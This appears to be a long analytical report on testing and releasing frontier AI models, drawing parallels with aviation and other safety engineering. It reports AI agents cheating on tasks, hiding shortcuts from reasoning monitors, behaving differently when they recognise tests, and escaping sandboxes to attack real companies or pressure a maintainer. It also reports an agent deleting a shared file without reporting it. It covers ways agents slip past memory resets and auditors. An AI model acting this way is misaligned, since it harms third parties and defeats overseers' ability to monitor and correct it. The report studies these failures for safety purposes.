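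Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. These are closer to hazards than to failure modes, and the list includes only dangers that someone anticipated. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* instead collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs or using websites. About 43 per cent of the complaints involve overeagerness, 17 per cent destructive actions and 7 per cent unauthorised access. The harm was irreversible or critical in 3 per cent.

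Nobody has verified these complaints, and a language model sorted them. Analysts also can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many tasks went well, and the complaints leave out failures that users never noticed. Analysts can make a more complete list of failure modes if they ask how the model can cause harm in one particular setting, rather than how it can fail in general.

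### A hazard analysis of an AI agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) observes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an imaginary AI company that uses an agent in its own research. The agent can edit code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. A weaker, trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious. Other software passes messages between them and resets the agent's memory. A security team can shut the agent down.

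The analysis concentrates on one loss, the theft of the company's secrets, and on one of 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside. Mylius worked through four of the unsafe control actions in detail:

| Unsafe control action | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The security team shuts the agent down too late | Research managers want urgent work finished, and the team lacks the authority to overrule them |
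| A memory reset leaves some memory intact | The reset function has a bug, and nothing checks whether it worked |
| The auditor approves malicious work | The agent's messages persuade the auditor, and nobody checks the decision |
| The agent keeps notes in the company's files | Each change is small and within its permissions, so the code review misses the pattern |

The failure in the last row can happen without any component breaking. Even if the memory reset works perfectly and the agent uses only permitted files, the agent can still carry information from one task to the next through those files.

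Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement. They did not intend it to be exhaustive, and Mylius argues that it would give more assurance if it covered causes like these, from software bugs to office politics.

Mylius's analysis is a good demonstration that STPA can be applied to AI agents, but weaker evidence that it works better than other methods. The analysis was of a design on paper, no second team tried a different method, and Mylius accepts that other systematic approaches might have found the same causes. STPA also treats the model as a single controller that might give a bad command, so it can identify which commands would be dangerous but doesn't explain how the model produces them.

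### Can developers expand an AI model's envelope?

Test pilots raise airspeed in steps, a method called envelope expansion. Developers could widen an agent's use in the same way if its uses can be ranked by severity, its behaviour changes smoothly between steps, and there is a warning before failure and enough time to stop.

Levels of access are the clearest to rank by how much harm they allow. An agent that can change files can do everything a read-only agent can, so with each new permission the worst possible outcome stays the same or gets worse. Autonomy works similarly, because an agent that runs longer without a check can do more before anyone intervenes. However, testing permissions separately is not enough, as the notes in the company's files show.

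The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A model that passes a hard test may therefore still fail easier ones.

Misbehaviour doesn't rise steadily with capability either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and counted the runs in which they tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) says GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. These differences show no clear trend and are small enough that they could be chance. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to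 cheat*, AISI also warns that a more capable model could do more damage at the same cheating rate and be harder to catch. Developers therefore have to track the chance of a failure separately from the harm it could do.

The evidence on smoothness is mostly discouraging. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a long record of good behaviour on solvable tasks is weak evidence of what the model will do when it gets stuck.

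A small change in an agent's surroundings can have a large effect too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent did when the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Tests on single agents would badly underestimate the risk in such a team, and adding agents as checkers might not help if they start cheating too.

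There are often warning signs. In 72 per cent of the cheating episodes in Thaman's tests, the model explicitly justified the cheating in its written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists no case in its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every incident. But the other 28 per cent of Thaman's episodes had no such justification, and AISI found that models did not always admit to cheating when asked, so a monitor that relies on written justifications or admissions will miss some cases.

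Whether developers can stop an agent in time depends on what it is doing. They can hold back a proposed action until someone approves it, whereas a test pilot cannot hold back flutter. METR also judges that agents are far from able to withstand a determined effort to shut them down. But much of an agent's value comes from working without needing approval for every step. In one test by the security company Gray Swan, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Shutting the agent down afterwards would not have restored the file.

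Stopping one agent may also come too late to prevent its teammates from misbehaving. In Vaid's experiments, 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Envelope expansion therefore works reasonably well for increasing agents' access and autonomy, provided that testers include difficult tasks and whole teams of agents and can block irreversible actions. It gives much less support for moving to a more capable model.

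### Forecasting rare behaviour

Test sets for language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a model answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, the rule of three implies only that its failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

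They call this the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. One trial would almost certainly record a pass, although the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. The forecast has four steps:

1. Researchers estimate each test query's elicitation probability, *p*. They either sample many answers or calculate the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful answer.
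2. They convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest.
3. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are among the test queries.
4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in service.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The straight line then means that:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants from the fit. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁶ probability. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so it should be 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts, even though the test might never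 have produced one.

This resembles plotting an aircraft's damping against airspeed, because researchers measure how close a system is to failure without waiting for it to fail. Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

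The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Most of the forecasts were also for the probability that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the team was right 75 per cent of the time in predicting when the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

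Many small probabilities can also add up. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and each receives one answer, then:

P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63 per cent. The team found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

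The team applied the same method to misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that prepare a model for different jobs, then forecast how likely the worst of them was to make the model choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, though, and its choices may not match what it does as an agent.

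The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion in service is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the forecasts hold that far. Jones and colleagues also assumed that queries in service would come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption, and so does a customer who finds a new use for the model. The method is therefore useful for estimating how a known kind of misuse grows with volume, but it can't reveal kinds of misuse that the test left out.

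Researchers can search for bad behaviour directly, by adjusting the query or retraining the model until the behaviour appears. They can find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss ones that do matter because they searched in the wrong place.

### Cheating rates on the engineering scale

Some unwanted behaviour is common enough to measure without forecasting. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results from across the range. The last column below assumes ten similar tasks with independent outcomes:

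| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% |

Sizewell B's shutdown software was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, so even the lowest of these rates is eight times higher. The comparison is rough, because most cheating does far less harm than a failed reactor shutdown, and the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of real work. But the rates are still far too high for a critical system's safety case to rely on the agent not cheating.

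The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences may be due to chance, because the uncertainty is wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Supporting the claim that a model cheats on at most one task in 1,000 would take 3,000 runs with no cheating, which is feasible for short tasks.

The harder problem is the test oracle, the means of judging whether a system behaved correctly. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and treats the rates it found as lower bounds, because this monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own search of old test records. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its records from one cybersecurity benchmark.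 The paper's own audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks found cheating in 33 per cent of runs. The two studies used different models and conditions, so the gap isn't all due to detection, but a low cheating rate means little without evidence about how well the oracle works.

### Does a repair remove the fault?

When programmers fix a fault in ordinary software, they can usually point to the lines they changed. Developers of an AI model usually change its behaviour by training it further, which adjusts many weights at once, or by giving it new instructions. If the measured failure rate then falls, the fault may be gone, it may now appear in other conditions, or the test may no longer detect it.

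Google found the last of these by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone judging the training by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, partly because the training had made that reasoning a worse guide to what the model did. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

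This training run shows that developers need to measure the behaviour itself, with a check that played no part in the training, though one run doesn't show that every repair hides a fault.

Instructions reduce cheating more than this example might suggest, but not reliably. Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, then tried harsher instructions that listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33 to 8.5 per cent of runs. Under the harshest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more than before, though with only 23 tasks per model, a few of these increases could be due to chance. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test equipment, so a monitor that checked only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

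Changing a model's environment can be more effective. Thaman found that simple measures to close off shortcuts reduced cheating by 87.7 per cent, from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, without making the models less successful at the tasks. These measures are a sound remedy where an operator controls the environment, but they don't remove the cause of the cheating, so the same model may still cheat wherever a shortcut remains open.

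### The advantages of AI as a test subject

In other respects, AI models are much easier to test than aircraft. Aircraft built to the same drawings vary in strength, while two copies of a model have identical weights. Testers can make a copy fail thousands of times without wearing it out, and can test many copies at once.

Testers can also save an agent's state just before it fails, then restart it from there with one thing changed, which air crash investigators can never do. Vaid's experiments similarly changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected, so both the label and seeing the cheat affected what the agents did.

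Developers also have some access to a model's internals. They can read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, as Jones and colleagues did, and they can record and alter the activity inside the network. They can't yet translate that activity into a full explanation of the model's behaviour. Of the five conditions for understanding a failure mode, reproducing the failure is therefore unusually easy with AI, while establishing its mechanism and bounds remains difficult.

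These advantages have limits. A dangerous query that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them. Restoring an agent's saved state doesn't bring back a file it has deleted or recall an email it has sent. Long tasks are also expensive to repeat, and outside testers often can't see the model's internals or word probabilities.

Tests on a perfect copy of an AI model are representative only if the copy behaves as it would in service. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities, however many copies they run.

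## AI models that recognise or leave the test

Engineers who test physical products can usually assume two things. The first is that a product doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. A wing bends the same way whether the load comes from a gust or a hydraulic jack. The second is that testing the product is safer than using it, at least for the public, as when Boeing broke the 777's wings in a test with nobody on board.

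Both assumptions have exceptions. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply, and Volkswagen sold millions of cars that behaved differently in laboratory tests than on the road. Testers of AI models can no longer treat either problem as an exception.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust by running the car through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the sequence from signs such as turning wheels and a motionless steering wheel. The software kept the exhaust treatment fully on during the test and turned it down on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. In September 2015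 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they covered a mode that drivers rarely used. More laboratory runs would only have measured that mode more precisely.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the code that changed how the cars behaved during tests, so investigators could look for it. An AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, because tests tend to resemble one another and the model learns from patterns. In that case, there is no line of code for its developers to find.

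### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked frontier models whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

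*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The study also found that every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, so the choice of transcripts could change the ranking. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

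These experiments show what models can do when asked. Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, give some evidence of what models notice unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the share of tests where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. For the later Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more such remarks than for earlier models. Counting remarks can miss a lot, though, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness of being tested.

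Anthropic has since begun examining models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. A judge scores how strongly any such recognition is connected to what the model does. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for a connection with a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the other test results for the effect of evaluation awareness.

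### Does recognition change behaviour?

Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. OpenAI also accepts that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

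In a small experiment in November 2026, peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a loophole that nobody had planted, which suggests that its low cheating rate on purpose-built traps may not carry over to ordinary tasks.

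Other studies have found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests under the two conditions, and another in which a model's remarks about being tested had limited influence on what it did. The effect seems to vary between models, so a developer has to measure it for each new one.

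A model's behaviour also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied the open model Qwen3-32B. When the model treated a request in its reasoning as a test of its ability to follow instructions, its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Adding either idea to its reasoning shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases.

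### Why the inference fails without deception

An AI model with no plan to deceive anyone can still produce misleading test results if its behaviour depends on a feature that is common in tests and rare in use. Similarly, a learner may drive more carefully during a driving test without trying to fool the examiner, but the examiner still sees different driving from what other road users will meet.

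Suppose a model cheats on 5 per cent of the tasks it takes for tests and 30 per cent of the others. It recognises 80 per cent of tests, and mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests. Its cheating rates are then:

In tests: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

In use: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%

More tests would give a more precise estimate of the 10 per cent, and leave the 27.5 per cent unknown.

Failure-free testing loses strength too. If a model fails to recognise only a fraction u of n test runs, then n runs without a failure limit its failure rate on tasks it takes for real to about:

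3 / (u × n)

If the model recognises none of the runs as tests, 3,000 clean runs support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, the unrecognised share, u, is 0.2 and the limit rises to one in 200. If it recognises all of them, the runs support no limit. Even the corrected limit may be too low, because the tests that a model fails to recognise may differ from real work in other ways.

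Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks because it expects no real consequences. Those risks are relatively harmless in a simulation, but the model may be wrong and take them in a real setting.

### Models that left the test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth among runs that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

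All four occurred in exercises from the same outside partner. The models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but someone had configured the environment wrongly and they did. The instructions also set no limits on which systems the models could attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analysed seven runs by four models:

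| Model | What it did outside the test | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
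| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Stopped once it concluded that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had been given false information. Its later experiments cast some doubt on this view. When researchers showed copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described its surroundings as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. When researchers reran one decision point with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 per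 cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it carried on about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task and that the model had acted recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. It has also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

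Meta and Google also confirmed incidents. CNN (August 2026) reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people or organisations. Nine of these runs involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, unlike in Anthropic's own incidents, AISI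 had deliberately given the agents internet access to make the test realistic.

### Lessons from rocket ranges

Rocket engineers have long tested machines that can leave the test site. Before a launch, they keep people, ships and aircraft out of the areas where debris could fall. A readiness review also checks the equipment, the procedures and the conditions for stopping. American rules limit expected public casualties to 0.0001 per launch. If a rocket strays from its corridor, a safety officer independent of the launch team can destroy it. On newer rockets, an onboard computer can do this instead.

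AI testers could adopt all three practices. An isolated network serves as the exclusion zone. A readiness review would check every internet connection and confirm that no fictional target shares its name with a real company and that the model can solve the task within the rules. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections and watching the runs live could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. AISI found that some of its instructions had led agents to conclude, wrongly, that the task had no permitted solution.

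Independent termination is harder to copy. A range safety system has its own tracking data, so errors in the rocket's guidance computer don't affect it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor should therefore be able to act on network traffic alone, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The monitor also needs testing. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in 2023, the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after the termination command.

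AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. These measures reduce the risk, but isolating an agent is less dependable than setting an exclusion zone for debris, because an agent can look for a way out, whereas physics limits how far debris can fall. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be sealed.

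### Getting evidence from beyond the test

Isolation can also make a test easier to recognise, because real work usually involves real websites and colleagues. Testers can make tests more realistic by taking genuine conversations and having the new model rewrite the last part, but Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. More realistic tests of agents may need live connections, a risk AISI took. Recorded websites and simulated colleagues can reduce the conflict between isolation and realism, but testers have to keep them convincing as models improve.

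Volkswagen's critics learned how its cars performed by measuring them on the road, and developers can likewise examine how models behave in actual use. This avoids the artificial test, but the evidence arrives only after people have begun to rely on the model, and reviewers must recognise failures without a scenario designed to reveal them. Monitoring may also get harder, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

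Researchers can also study the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models it examined. Suppressing such a signal during a test might reveal how the model would behave if it thought the task was real. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card in which this suppression moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Such a result is a useful warning, but the method can't yet certify that a model is safe. Zhuang and Aranguri showed that total awareness can fall while the part that affects safety stays the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to react to tests and found that altering its internal signals changed its behaviour less than telling it whether it was being tested.

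Anthropic's attempt to recreate the Mythos 5 incident shows how hard it is to check whether a problem has been fixed. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet, and Anthropic can't safely run it there.

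## Deciding when a frontier AI model may be used

A company with a new frontier AI model has to decide whether to release it, even though the model may behave differently in use than it did in tests. In the United States, the company still largely makes this decision itself, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs a public authority's approval before its airliner can carry passengers.

### How developers decide

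Leading developers publish policies based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company considers a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what these policies usually contain. In practice, a decision goes roughly like this:

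1. The company tests the model during training, before release and again afterwards. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because ordinary use may not reveal it.
2. If the model may have reached a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the weights.
3. Senior staff judge whether the safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, the policy tells the company to halt development or release.
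4. The company publishes the main results in a system card.
5. It decides who gets access, and with which safeguards.

Anthropic's recent releases illustrate the last step. *AI #172*, a newsletter from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave the public a model with strong safeguards in the same class as the restricted Claude Mythos. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This limits access to the most dangerous abilities, but Fable reaches the whole public at once, unlike a robotaxi fleet, which grows gradually.

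| | Airliner certification | Release of a frontier model in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The regulator | Mainly the developer |
| Who decides | The regulator | The developer's executives |
| What they approve | One aircraft type, for stated conditions | A model that customers can put to many uses |
| How rare a catastrophe must be | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition | No agreed figure |
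| After a major change | The regulator must approve it | The developer follows its own policy |

Certification is less independent than the table suggests, because manufacturers' own engineers do much of the checking, but the FAA can still refuse.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It judges software as part of a particular function on a particular aircraft. An authority that worked this way with AI would approve a hospital's system for sorting emergency patients, but not the model inside it for general use.

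### Arguments that a model is safe enough

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to write safety cases for their models and governments to encourage them. The cases that researchers have sketched since then rely mainly on three arguments:

- Inability: the model can't do the harm, even if someone tries hard to make it.
- Safeguards: the model could do the harm, but filters, monitors or isolation will prevent it.
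- Trustworthiness: the model could do the harm, but it will behave as its developers intend.

Inability is the simplest to argue. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a published template for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks. A much shorter version, with invented figures, might go like this:

1. To break into a well-defended company, an unskilled attacker would need the model to exploit a software flaw that nobody has fixed.
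2. The company's test tasks are no harder than doing this in reality.
3. The model failed all 300 test runs.
4. No attacker could get much more out of the model than the testers did.
5. Therefore the model can't help an unskilled attacker to break in.

The test result in step 3 is weaker than it looks. By the rule of three, 300 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The company could fix this by running more tests.

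Step 4 is the weakest premise, and more runs of the same test would not strengthen it. Testers have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while attackers can build better tools after the release, divide the job into easier parts, or retrain the model if they obtain its weights. The model might also perform below its ability when it detects that it is being tested. The company can test with better tools than attackers are likely to have and repeat the tests every few months, but it still has to judge how much margin is enough.

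Developers of the strongest AI models can no longer argue that their models are unable to carry out cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These developers therefore have to argue that their safeguards will prevent harm or that the model is trustworthy. The safeguards have to hold against people who learn from each failed attempt, and the argument fails if someone steals the model's weights. An argument from trustworthiness depends heavily on tests of the model's behaviour, which are least reliable when the model can recognise them.

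### Objections from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, University of York, 2026) criticises most AI safety cases for starting when the model is finished and addressing only whether it is safe to release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The paper argues that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. Tests such as firing birds into the engine are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

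They also find too little hazard analysis and risk control behind AI safety cases. For an AI model, this work could mean changing the training data so that the model never learns certain weapons-related material, or considering, before building a new design, whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made, as with the Nimrod.

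Some of the flaws they found are basic. One published safety case goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Their most damaging point is that the long use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, which advocates cite in their favor, doesn't support the AI version if AI developers borrow the name without the methods.

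The engine comparison is less apt in one respect, because AI developers usually can't predict how a change to the training data will affect a model's behaviour, whereas an engine designer can calculate how thickening a blade will change its strength. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Starting the case earlier would help developers notice hazards and remove some of them, but they would still have to rely on tests of the finished model far more than engine makers do.

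Bloomfield and Rushby complain that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Safety depends on a model's surroundings, including untrained users, the organisations that employ them and the network that delivers updates. They mention the CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty update disabled computers around the world. They also object that AI safety frameworks concentrate on malicious users and extreme disasters. A mediocre model can do harm when a company uses it for a job that needs a reliable one.

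The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the makers of each application must do the hazard analysis, and that model developers should ask which general claims would help those makers most. But Lee and colleagues point out that the developer may update the model without giving the application's owner a say, so evidence about the old version may no longer apply.

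In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby also found no company or national framework that mentioned guards or layers of defence. That criticism is now out of date, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes (isolated environments) for models in research, close monitoring when the company's own staff use them, and further protections when the public uses them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. Such a case would have to show that the risk was very low, and a company that couldn't show this would have to stop while its competitors continued. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also expects safety cases to harm people's reasoning about the risks (bad "epistemic effects") and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply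 that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his concern about reasoning, but it doesn't address whether companies could produce high-assurance cases in time.

### Moving the decision back to training

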